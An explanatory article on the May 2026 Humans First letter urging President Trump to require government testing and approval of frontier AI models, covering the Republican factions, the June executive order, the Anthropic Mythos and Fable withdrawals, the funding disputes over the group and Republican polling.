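# The Republican split over AI vetting: the May 2026 Humans First letter and the Trump administration's light-touch policy

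## What is being argued about, and who is on each side?

In May 2026 more than 60 political allies of President Donald Trump asked him to require government testing and approval of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models before companies release them. The conservative group Humans First organised their letter, and its best-known signatory was Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. The request went against the administration's policy. According to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (MAGA is Trump's "Make America Great Again" movement), the prevailing view inside the White House was that America would win the AI race by keeping regulation light and getting rid of most state AI laws.

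Both sides support President Trump. They disagree about whether the company that built a new AI model or the government should decide when it can be released.

### Frontier models and dangerous abilities

The letter concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and answer a chemistry question, although its developer did not build it specifically for any of those jobs. Developers therefore learn much of what a new model can do only by testing it after training. The set of frontier models also changes as the technology improves, so a rule about them needs a way to decide which models it covers. The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 (the June order) relies on classified tests of cyber ability. A model that passes a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the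 White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) assigns that decision to the director of the National Security Agency.

AI models' ability to break into computers alarmed Washington in 2026. A cyberattack takes several steps, and ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists them in its summary of that year's *International AI Safety Report* as reconnaissance, finding a weakness, developing the attack, carrying it out and keeping access afterwards. A model that can do several of these in a row lets less skilled people carry out attacks and lets skilled people attack more targets. In April 2026 Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, announced such a model, Mythos. The company said it could find and exploit "zero-day" flaws, which a program's maker does not yet know about, in every major operating system and web browser.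 Anthropic let only selected partners use the model, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Defenders also want such models, to find and repair flaws in their own software, so a rule that keeps a model off the market also keeps it from them.

The other fear is that a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, which is harder for outsiders to judge. ASIS International, citing the same report, noted that researchers who study how AI might assist weapons development, or who publish their results, may inadvertently break national security laws or weapons treaties. Much of the relevant data is also classified. Governments do study the risk, and the British AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research into more than 30 frontier systems, in chemistry and biology as well as cyber. But the threshold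 in the June order covers only cyber ability.

### Testing, approval and withdrawal

Press reports use "vetting" and "review" for at least four different arrangements. The headline of the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026) mentions only tests, but the signatories also wanted approval.

A hypothetical model, Heron, makes the differences easier to see. Its developer finishes training it in March and plans to give it to a few trusted partners on 1 May and sell it to everyone from 1 June. The developer doesn't know that a cleverly worded request will get Heron to break into the control systems of water utilities.

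Under voluntary testing, the developer chooses whether to show Heron to the government. If it does and the testers find the trick, they tell the developer, which can then fix the problem, delay the launch or go ahead on 1 June as planned. Testing in the United States already worked this way before the June order. Fortune (2026) reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, had completed more than 40 evaluations by early May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Taft, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the companies that had submitted models.

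The June order involves more agencies and still lets companies choose whether to submit their models. Those that do would submit them up to 30 days before release to "other trusted partners". Bond and Shivaram (2026), in *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, instead described the limit as up to 30 days before public release. For Heron, the order's wording makes the earliest submission date 1 April, not 2 May as the news report implies.

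Under mandatory testing, the law requires the developer to hand Heron over. The testers find the trick, and the government can warn the water utilities. The developer may still sell Heron on 1 June, because a legislature can require a test without setting a pass mark. The European Union's AI Act requires evaluation of advanced models, as the German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026) points out.

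Under government approval, also known as licensing or preclearance, Heron stays off the market until an official body permits its release. If the testers find the trick, the developer will have to fix it first. If the testers are busy and have not started by 1 June, Heron still can't be released, and neither could a harmless model. The usual comparison is with medicines, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve before their makers may sell them. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council at the White House, made this comparison on 6 May 2026. Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quotes him as saying that the administration was studying a process in which models would be released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug".

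The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of AI, called for a milder version, a mandatory review that would let the government block systems posing an unacceptable national security risk. Congress could write such a law so that Heron goes on sale on 1 June unless officials object in time. For the developer of a harmless model, that is very different from a rule that bars release until officials approve it.

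A power to withdraw a model applies after release and requires no test beforehand. Suppose Heron has been on sale for two weeks when somebody shows officials the trick, and they order the developer to cut off its users. Something similar happened on 12 June 2026, when the government told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for every customer, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company saw no other way to be sure of complying. The CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not itself order a general shutdown, which many short accounts omit. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known American use of export-control powers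 of this kind.

Anthropic says that in the weeks before it launched Fable 5, it worked with the US government, the British institute and private testers on thousands of hours of attempts to defeat the model's safeguards. A developer can therefore cooperate with voluntary testing and still lose its users after release.

In practice, the line between voluntary testing and government approval can blur. The White House reportedly stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, although no licensing rule existed. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, called this "a kind of ad hoc licensing process". It lends some support to the worry among opponents of approval that companies will come to treat a favourable result in voluntary testing as permission they need. Even so, the administration distinguishes testing from approval. Axios reported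 that officials who supported testing had backed away from the idea that the government should approve models. Whether it should is the main disagreement between those officials and the people who signed the letter.

### The populist right and the accelerationists

The populist right is the part of Trump's coalition that distrusts large technology companies. Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and now host of the "War Room" podcast, is its best-known voice. Amy Kremer chairs Humans First. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* describes her as a longtime activist in the conservative Tea Party movement.

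Job losses come up most often. Bannon had been warning his audience about them for more than a year before the letter. The president's team answers that AI is likely to create many new jobs, but the Washington Examiner found groups such as Humans First unconvinced. The populists also fear for children. WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems* lists children, workers and the American "way of life" among the things the signatories thought were under threat. The populists also complain that nobody holds the companies to account. The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI some in MAGA world fret* quotes Kremer as saying that there are "more regulations on a ham sandwich" from a street corner than on AI. Some of the unease is religious, and Kahn wrote that many devout Christians regard the technology as a kind of false god.

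Approval before release would address some of these fears better than others. Testers can find out whether Heron will break into a water utility, but not whether it will put bookkeepers out of work, which a model could do even after passing every security check. They could in principle look for harm to children, but the government would first have to decide that such harm was grounds for holding a model back. For someone worried mainly about jobs, approval is mostly a way to gain some control over companies that now answer to no one.

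Accelerationists want companies to develop AI as fast as possible, with little regulation. The leading example in Trump's coalition is David Sacks, a Silicon Valley venture capitalist. He was the White House "AI and crypto czar", the official in charge of policy on both, until 26 March 2026, when Reuters reported that he was stepping down. He had been a special government employee, a status limited to 130 days of service (Mitchell, 2026, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*). He stayed on as an adviser, co-chairing the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, and in May he attended official briefings on a planned order about model testing. Ryan Baasch, who works on Hassett's National Economic Council, was said to be promoting Sacks's views inside the White House (Axios, 2026, *Inside the White House's AI power center*).

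Sacks fears losing to China above all. He sees the two countries in a race that may be existential, and expects regulation to make the United States fall behind. He also has a more specific argument about cyberattacks. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reports that in May he told Fox Business that models from China and other actors would have advanced cyber abilities within about six months, so "the real issue is not what the American labs do" and the government should be hardening its systems. This is a good reason not to rely on American approval as the only defence, but a weaker reason to skip testing, since officials who had examined Heron in April would know which utilities needed repairs before a Chinese equivalent arrived.

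Sacks also fears bureaucracy. Kahn, citing Politico, reported that Sacks had warned Trump that voluntary vetting would become licensing in all but name, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) reports that when Trump signed the June order, Sacks assured his followers that it was not an "FDA for AI" and expressly ruled out licensing.

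This camp includes people with a commercial interest in AI, but the industry is divided. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies both develop advanced models, lobbied Trump against the planned order. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they favoured it. Anthropic has gone further and said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the process is transparent and set out in statute.

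Two senior officials told Politico that the White House had three camps rather than two, according to TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026), and several important people fit neither label used here. Susie Wiles, a veteran political strategist who was White House chief of staff until November 2026, did not usually handle AI from day to day, but she was receptive when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised concerns about what Mythos could do to the financial sector. She also publicly rebuked Hassett for his comparison with drug approval, writing that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". Hassett retreated, telling CNBC that nobody wanted a "giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs". He still held his job on 29 November 2026, the date of CBS News' *Kevin Hassett on "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan"*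 (2026).

The camps had unequal access to the president. Bannon and Kremer, who were outside the government, wrote Trump a letter, while Sacks could telephone him even though he had also left his post.

### Timeline

- 11 December 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14365 (the December order), directed against state AI laws.
- April 2026: Anthropic announces Mythos and restricts access to it.
- 15 May 2026: Humans First sends its letter to Trump. The press reports it three days later.
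- 21 May 2026: Trump calls off the signing of an order on voluntary model review, saying that it could get in the way of the American lead over China, as reported in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026).
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs a revised version, Executive Order 14409 (the June order).
- 12 June to 1 July 2026: Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the export-control directive, then restores them once the government relaxes it, as told by Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.
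- Mid-October 2026: Humans First publishes an "America First AI Policy" platform that includes export controls and visa restrictions, according to Gold (2026), in *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*.
- 6 November 2026: Trump replaces Wiles with Stephen Miller, days after Republicans lose control of Congress, according to LAist's *Trump replaces Susie Wiles with Stephen Miller as chief of staff* (2026).

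## What did the letter ask for, and who signed it?

Humans First sent the letter to Trump on Friday 15 May 2026, and Axios published it the following Monday. Officials were already debating AI policy. On 4 May the New York Times had reported that they were considering an executive order to create an AI working group that could oversee testing before release, as Hardin (2026) recounted in *White House working group on AI* for the Future of Life Institute. Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the week the letter was sent, and the Washington Examiner noted that they had discussed possibly working together on "guardrails" for AI.

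### The case for approval

The signatories argued mainly on national security grounds. They wrote that AI had gone far beyond chatbots that help with homework, and that frontier systems could endanger cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, the financial system, elections, biosecurity and the armed forces if companies deployed them recklessly or without proper safeguards. Gizmodo's *Steve Bannon Petitions Trump to Review New AI Models Before Their Release* quotes the passage. According to The Decoder, the signatories also argued that people were already using AI for sophisticated cyberattacks, targeted disinformation and automated fraud, and that the next generation of models would bring risks on a different scale.

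Job losses, Bannon's usual theme, take up little of the published text. WCBM reports that the signatories mentioned threats to workers and children. But the sentence leading up to their demand is about systems that could help design bioweapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. SAN's *Conservative group pushes Trump to ditch Big Tech over AI concerns* presents job losses as part of the letter's argument, although the warning it cites came from Bannon's commentary. Kremer, by contrast, told the Washington Examiner in *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) that she got involved because of stories about chatbots manipulating children, and about adults who got help from AI to commit crimes or take their own lives. The administration was probably most receptive to the national security argument, since Mythos had already alarmed some of its officials.

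The signatories wrote that these systems "can now, or soon will be able to" do the three things they feared. That wording covers claims with quite different amounts of evidence. Mythos makes the fear about infrastructure easy to believe, but there is much less public evidence on bioweapons. The signatories could reply that a rule has to be in place before the systems have the ability, and that waiting for public proof of a bioweapon would be absurd.

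The case for government approval also depends on the premise that developers can't be relied on to hold back a dangerous model. "We know that we cannot trust these companies to police themselves," the signatories wrote. They complained that some of the largest AI companies were racing to build ever more powerful systems with little accountability, and that some companies had openly discussed selling their most capable systems to countries with different values. A safety test would do little about such sales. Export controls, which Gold reported among Humans First's proposals in October, would address them more directly.

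Recent events did not entirely bear out the claim about self-policing. The Daily Beast's report on the letter, *MAGA Revolt as 60 Rebels Gang Up to Confront Trump*, noted that Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public when no law required it to. Google, Microsoft and xAI had just agreed to give the government early access to their models. But a company that voluntarily restrains itself can change its mind, and a competitor with an equally capable model may choose differently. The signatories came closer to this argument when they wrote that no private corporation should have "unilateral authority" to deploy technology that could profoundly affect national security. That objection would apply even if every current chief executive behaved well. Humans First gave a similar warning after welcoming the June order, saying that the country could not rely on the companies "to voluntarily do what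 is right", The Standard reported.

The signatories also wrote that governments strictly control nuclear materials and certify aviation systems, and that the most powerful AI deserves "the same seriousness and care". Nuclear controls largely determine who may hold a material and what they may do with it, while aviation certification establishes whether an aircraft design is safe enough to carry passengers. Approving each AI model before deployment is closer to certification, and works only as well as the tests used to judge the model.

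The appeal to "America First" responds to an objection that any Trump ally would expect, that regulation helps China. The signatories agreed that America should lead the world in AI innovation, but they wanted the innovation to be responsible. They wrote that the country had not become great by allowing "unelected elites to experiment on the public without safeguards or accountability". Axios took the "elites" to be the heads of the AI companies, though the signatories named none of them. The signatories put protecting Americans ahead of speed but didn't say how much speed to give up. The published passages leave David Sacks's main argument largely unanswered, since they don't estimate how long approval would take or consider what should happen if a Chinese developer released a comparable model while an American one waited.

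The signatories presented approval as an example of the "strong, principled, and pragmatic leadership" Trump had already shown, rather than accusing him of failing. Kremer believes this kind of approach can work. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* quotes her as saying, "I know the president can be moved on issues."

### The demand

The signatories said they "support proposed policies" that would bar companies from deploying potentially dangerous frontier systems without "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval". Testing, evaluation and vetting overlap. Government approval was the requirement that even sympathetic officials would not accept.

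WCBM, The Decoder, Gizmodo and The Daily Beast reported a request for an executive order, and the news agency AFP, in an article carried by The Standard, wrote of a "decree". None of them quoted words from the letter that ask for one. Axios, which broke the story, did not mention such a request, and the sentence it quoted leaves open whether the president or Congress should act. The letter or Humans First's publicity for it probably did include the request, because so many outlets reported it, though news sites also borrow from one another. An order was also the obvious instrument, since the signatories were writing to the president and his staff were already considering one. Whether the request was for an order or for legislation matters legally, because a president can use an order to direct powers that Congress or the Constitution has already given him, while a new licensing power over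 private companies would normally need a statute.

Bannon put the demand more strongly than the signatories did, telling Axios that "we must have mandatory testing and government approval". The signatories had expressed support for "proposed policies" covering potentially dangerous systems, but Bannon described testing and approval as necessary and didn't limit them to those systems. He has elsewhere called AI "the most dangerous technology in the history of mankind".

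The letter's demand covers only potentially dangerous frontier systems, so it would not apply to an AI spelling checker. The Daily Beast overstated the demand when it wrote that the signatories wanted the government to approve "all AI models".

In another respect, most of the coverage made the demand sound narrower than it was. Headlines described vetting before release, but the signatories wrote "deployed", and The Daily Beast quotes their warning that dangerous systems could be "released publicly, or used by the companies themselves". The developer of Heron, the hypothetical model that is good at breaking into water utilities, finishes training it in March and could use it on the company's own software the next day. A rule about deployment might apply at that point, which would involve officials in the company's daily work, whereas a rule about public release would not apply until June.

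### The signatories

Slightly more than 60 individuals signed the letter. WCBM gives the most exact figure, "Steve Bannon and 60 others", which makes 61. SAN's count of three named people and "more than 50 other conservatives" is consistent with that total. The idea that 60 groups signed may come from descriptions such as The Decoder's, which called the signatories a coalition of conservative organisations before listing people by name. Many of those people work for organisations, but their signatures do not commit their employers.

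| Background | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Conservative politics and media | Steve Bannon, host of "War Room"; Amy Kremer, chair of Humans First; Ryan Girdusky, founder of the 1776 Project PAC, a political action committee |
| AI policy | Brendan Steinhauser, Alliance for Secure AI; Jason Van Beek, Future of Life Institute |
| Family policy | Michael Toscano, Institute for Family Studies |
| Universities | Geoffrey Miller, psychologist at the University of New Mexico |
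| Churches | Around three dozen pastors and other church leaders |
| Local politics | Regional activists from the MAGA movement |

Church leaders were the largest group of signatories, although Bannon got the headlines. WCBM counted around three dozen of them, close to six in ten signatories. The Washington Stand's *The MAGA Revolt Against AI Reveals a Deeper Battle Over Authority* (2026), a conservative commentary, gives a consistent figure of more than 30 pastors. Although pastors have no special knowledge of how to test an AI model, Daniel Schiff, who studies technology policy at Purdue University, saw their congregations as part of the coalition's strength. He told WCBM that the coalition could raise money, fund candidates and "talk to church groups", but he was unsure that the letter by itself would change anything.

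AFP described the group as "dozens of activists, most of them conservatives". This is more careful than the descriptions in Axios, which called the whole group loyal allies of the president, and Fortune (2026), which called them "MAGA loyalists". The loyalist label fits Kremer, who founded Women for Trump and helped obtain the permit for the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, though Transformer notes that she took no part in the attack. But Steinhauser and Van Beek work for organisations that focus on AI risk, and they would have had reason to support a rule like this under any president.

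Some signatories also had earlier ties. Steinhauser was a Tea Party organiser like Kremer, and he recommended her when the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, was looking for someone to lead the conservative half of Humans First. Critics cite the group's origins at the Center as evidence that it is not a genuine grassroots group.

### What the letter left open

Even if Trump had agreed to everything in the letter, his officials would still have had to design the vetting system. Axios, the Washington Examiner, Gizmodo and The Daily Beast all quoted the letter at some length, but none reported that it defined which models were covered, named a responsible agency, listed tests or set a deadline.

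The phrase "potentially dangerous" leaves unclear which models need approval. It could cover every frontier model or only the dangerous ones, but in the second case somebody has to examine a model to find out whether the rule requires an examination. Heron's developer did not know about the water utilities and might have left Heron off the list in good faith.

Another letter to the White House that month avoided this circularity by using spending and revenue thresholds. *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, proposed covering any developer that had spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the past 12 months, and any frontier developer with at least $500 million in annual revenue from AI products and services. Affiliated companies would be counted together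 so that a developer couldn't avoid the rule by splitting up. The group argued that technical thresholds may soon go out of date, and that much of what an AI system can do now comes from the software and computing power around the model. The rule would exempt small developers, but its drawback is that it would also miss a cheap model with a dangerous ability.

The choice of agency would affect what the testers looked for. CAISI already had experience with voluntary tests, while an intelligence agency would know more about cyberattacks and could use classified information. Neither is an obvious judge of threats to election integrity, which the signatories also list. Officials would also need to decide what counts as passing. A model that explains basic microbiology gives a would-be bioweapon maker some help, but a textbook does too, so a workable test has to measure how much the model adds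 to what the person could already find.

The timing is also unclear, since approval before deployment could mean before Heron goes to partners in May, before it goes on sale in June, or before the company uses the model itself. The distinction would have mattered for Mythos, which only selected partners could use. Developers would also want to know how long officials could take, and whether a model would count as approved if officials hadn't responded by the end of that period.

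The consequences of a failed test are just as unclear. Officials might let the developer repair Heron and resubmit it, allow a limited release to people who defend computer networks, or refuse permission altogether. A developer would want to know on what grounds officials could refuse and whether it could appeal to a court. Anthropic had particular reason to care, because earlier in 2026 the administration had designated it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", and the company had sued. Without limits on the grounds for refusal, officials in such a dispute could hold up a model for reasons unrelated to its safety.

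The letter left out details that a bill would need, which probably made it easier for pastors, campaign organisers and AI policy specialists all to sign it. The lack of detail also made the demand easier to accept in part, because an administration that disliked approval could offer more testing and say that it had listened.

Some of the signatories' employers later supported a more detailed request. In September 2026 the Alliance for Secure AI, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies joined other groups in signing a letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The groups asked for binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. They did not ask for government approval of each model before release.

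## Does the letter speak for Republican voters or for outside funders?

Some conservatives call Humans First an "astroturf" group, meaning a campaign funded by wealthy donors but presented as a grassroots movement. They are largely right about how it started, since staff of the Center for AI Safety set it up and the Center lent it its first money. But polls in 2026 repeatedly found that most Republicans wanted compulsory testing of advanced AI, presumably regardless of who paid for the letter. Their support for the letter's full demand, government approval, is harder to establish.

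### How Humans First began

By May 2025, Joe Allen, a writer and editor for Bannon's "War Room", was summing up his views on AI as "Humans First". He told Transformer that he began discussing a new group that summer with Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, who run the Center. Zhang and a colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated the group in California in January 2026. Jeremy Ornstein, one of the group's organisers, said the Center had incubated it and given it a loan, to be repaid from later donations, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*.

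The group was cross-party at first. Kremer led its conservative wing, and Alexander McCoy, who had helped organise events for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, led the liberal one. Ornstein had been a key organiser in the Sunrise Movement, a climate group that opposed Trump. In March 2026 close to 75 people attended a meeting in a Manhattan church. Half an hour after it started, David Sacks used X to share an essay attacking Humans First, which he called "a censorship power play". His post got more than 21 million views, and Elon Musk shared it, calling the essay "troubling".

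A month after that meeting, Humans First relaunched as a group of "grassroots conservatives" led by Kremer. She told the Washington Examiner that working together had been a great idea in theory, but that the left and right "operate in completely different ways". Transformer's reporting suggests that the attacks were also a significant reason for the change, because the president listened to critics such as Sacks. Allen, who wanted a nonpartisan movement, left, and the liberal wing began forming a separate organisation.

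### The astroturf charge

Jordan Schachtel, a conservative writer, wrote the essay that Sacks shared, *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, for The Dossier. "EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Many of its followers want AI developed more cautiously. Schachtel argued that the movement's donors were Bay Area progressives whom conservatives would never trust, so they needed a group that did not look like theirs. He wrote that the Humans First Instagram account had once shown almost only staff of organisations close to the movement. He also said that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute had invited Allen to a private gathering and then to a conference in New Orleans, which produced a declaration that Bannon signed.

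Other reporting supports Schachtel on who founded the group. His claim about its purpose is much weaker. He thinks "safety" is a cover for controlling what AI systems may say, but the letter that Humans First sent two months later was about bioweapons, infrastructure and financial markets. The signatories left the tests undefined, so he could reply that officials might one day use them against political content. That would be a reason to write the tests into law, but it doesn't show that censorship was the aim. Schachtel also allowed that Bannon's distrust of AI might be genuine, and wrote that the coalition's architects "didn't build these views. They harvested them." If so, the donors paid to organise an opinion that conservatives already held.

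Humans First borrowed money from the Center, which had earlier received grants from Open Philanthropy. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, finances Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with roots in effective altruism that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It had given the Center more than $10.5 million by early 2024, according to Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its own main funder. In the summer of 2026, Kremer said that Humans First had not yet repaid the loan and declined to say how large it was.

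Kremer has denied any connection with Moskovitz. "We have not taken any money from him," she told the Washington Examiner, adding that he had not donated to the Center for several years and that Humans First was already separate from it when she joined. Her denial fits the evidence if she means direct donations. But his foundation helped fund the Center, which helped fund Humans First, and outsiders can't tell whether the loan came from his grants or somebody else's. Her claim that the two groups were already separate is less convincing, because the Center was still helping to choose Humans First's leaders when Steinhauser recommended her.

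The Center rejected the suggestion that effective altruists had used it to plant a conservative front, and wrote on X that "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better". Allen told NBC News that he had not been "head-hunted and stooged". Neither statement addresses the size of the loan. Tax filings may eventually help clarify the funding, but a nonprofit formed in January 2026 would not normally file its first annual return until 2027, and the public copy need not name donors. Humans First did not answer when Transformer asked whether it had other funders. Kremer could settle much of the argument by publishing the loan agreement and a list of large donors.

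Berrien's *Fake MAGA?*, an article for the conservative Daily Wire, made the smaller complaint that Humans First used Action Network, an online organising platform that serves progressive causes. That is embarrassing for a conservative group, but not very surprising for one that began with a liberal wing. Humans First called itself nonpartisan in March and adopted the "America First" label in April, so Berrien was wrong to present the nonpartisan description as a retreat from "America First".

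### The $5.9 billion figure

The largest figure in the dispute, $5.9 billion over six years, comes from the Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group. The Washington Examiner cited it just after stating that effective altruists had spent billions on shaping the AI debate, so readers could easily conclude that the whole sum went to AI politics.

Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine*, a summary of the group's report, counts money from a network of donors and people connected to Anthropic, but not all of that money pays for lobbying for AI regulation. Coefficient Giving's $3.9 billion in grants appears to be the largest part, and those grants cover many subjects, including malaria nets. The Next Web reported that Coefficient expected to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to global health charities. The foundation called that a one-off surge, so the health share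 was probably smaller in other years.

The Bull Moose Project puts the network's political donations at more than $611 million, about a tenth of the total, with 99.8 percent going to Democrats. Conservatives have good reason to notice that split. But the group's president, Aiden Buzzetti, claimed in *New Report on the Pervasive Influence of Effective Altruists* that the network had spent $6 billion "totally in support of Democrats and left-wing causes", which the summary's own figures contradict. The summary includes the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute in the network but does not mention Humans First.

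The Bull Moose Project has its own allies. It shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which a former Trump chief of staff oversees, according to Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. By September 2026 the administration had adopted the project's theme and was attacking effective altruism for promoting AI "doom", according to *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026).

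### The industry's money

Kremer responded to her critics by telling the Washington Examiner that a number of people had taken money from "big AI" and would not speak out "because they've been bought and paid for". The article names none of them. Transformer did identify Schachtel in the summer of 2026 as a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, a pro-AI political group. It did not say when he took the job, so this does not show that anyone paid him to write the essay.

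There is better evidence that the industry's allies pay for the appearance of public support. Build American AI is a nonprofit offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates). Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reports that the group does not have to disclose its donors. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* reports that it had received $500,000 from Leading the Future by the end of 2025, and that its advertisements asked people for their contact details so that they could help the American industry "beat China". A marketing agency working for the group offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the Chinese threat, according to Pixel Envy, which cites Wired.

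OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was among the largest donors to Leading the Future. In a statement quoted by Obsolete, OpenAI itself denied funding either group or having any corporate affiliation with them.

Republican candidates could get help from both camps in 2026. In July, Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports AI safeguards, announced a $15 million project for Republicans. It began with more than $7 million in advertising and featured Representative Byron Donalds and Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. The nonprofit said it had raised $80 million for its work with both parties, $20 million of it from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

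The industry's side promised more money. Innovation Council Action planned a $100 million campaign for MAGA candidates. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* reports that Meta put $45 million into a super PAC that so far appeared to favour Republicans, and that an industry super PAC pledged $5 million to help Donalds become governor of Florida. Donalds therefore had support from both camps.

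Promises were a poor guide to spending. Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found that Innovation Council had stayed out of the primaries, in which Leading the Future spent more than $22 million and Public First more than $13 million. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future had spent $28.4 million by mid-October and had gone a whole quarter without a new donation. Much of that spending had little to do with Republicans, including $8.2 million to oppose Alex Bores, a New York Democrat. Leading the Future also spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

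Kremer says that her side "will never be able to compete" with the technology companies' money. This is true of Humans First, but supporters of AI regulation as a whole had plenty of money, including a contribution from Anthropic to Public First Action. Humans First's main campaign in March asked politicians to refuse contributions from major AI companies, which include Anthropic. Public First Action can hide its other donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticises this practice and notes the contrast with Leading the Future. None of the reporting on these political committees traces their money to Humans First.

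### What Republicans told pollsters

On 22 May 2026, the day after Trump called off his order on model review, the Future of Life Institute released a poll in which large majorities of Republican voters supported testing and a power to block dangerous models. The institute had an interest in the result because it wants mandatory review and one of its staff signed the letter. Kahn, who reported the poll, did not give the sample size or the exact questions.

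Two other AI policy groups published more detail. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), conducted by the polling company Morning Consult, includes the full wording of every question. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) used online panels of volunteers and asked several questions in more than one form.

Two polls came from organisations with no position on AI regulation to promote. Fox News randomly sampled a national voter file (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with a research institute at the University of Chicago, used a panel recruited by random sampling. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports its results.

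| Poll in 2026 | People interviewed | Position | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, May (from Kahn) | Republican voters | Government tests models before release | 79% |
| | | Government can block models that threaten national security | 87% |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, 8–10 May | 750 Republican voters | Law requires independent security testing | 71% |
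| | | Government can delay a model that experts find seriously dangerous | 81% |
| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June | 1,007 likely voters, about 339 of them Republicans | Mandatory safety testing before release | 72% |
| | | Formal review before release | 66% |
| Fox News, 15–18 May (from Balara) | 1,002 registered voters | Protecting the public comes before promoting innovation | 77% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September (from Labow) | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast | 54% |

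The advocacy groups' figures are higher than AP-NORC's mainly because the groups asked about something different. A person can think AI is developing at about the right pace and still want it tested. Labow reports no question about testing or approval, so the AP-NORC poll confirms that many Republicans are uneasy but doesn't show which policy they would choose. The Fox News result is closer to the subject, but "protecting the public" is easy to favour, and slightly more voters in that poll assigned a great deal of responsibility to the technology industry (54 percent) than to the federal government (51 percent).

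In both polls that asked about blocking or delaying a release, Republicans supported that power more than they supported testing, even though it is more drastic. The wording probably explains this. Both questions were about models that experts had already found to be a serious threat, and few people want to release such a model. Neither question included the possibility that harmless models would be delayed, or that officials would be wrong or hold a grudge.

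Americans for Responsible Innovation did ask about approval. Half of its Republican respondents preferred a safety review like the FDA's for new medicines, 41 percent said the government must approve AI systems before release, and 9 percent chose neither. These figures may overstate support for the letter. FDA review ends in approval or refusal, so the two main answers were nearly the same policy, and people who wanted voluntary testing could only choose "neither". When another question in the same poll offered voluntary testing by companies, 17 percent chose it and 12 percent wanted no testing standards.

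The poll's wording also gave Republicans a cue. When told that Trump was considering a plan to test advanced systems, 77 percent supported it. Given a choice between Sacks, quoted as saying "We've got to let the private sector cook", and Scott Bessent, quoted as promising to make sure "that things stay safe", they preferred Bessent by 71 percent to 12. Quoting Sacks on China would have made the comparison fairer.

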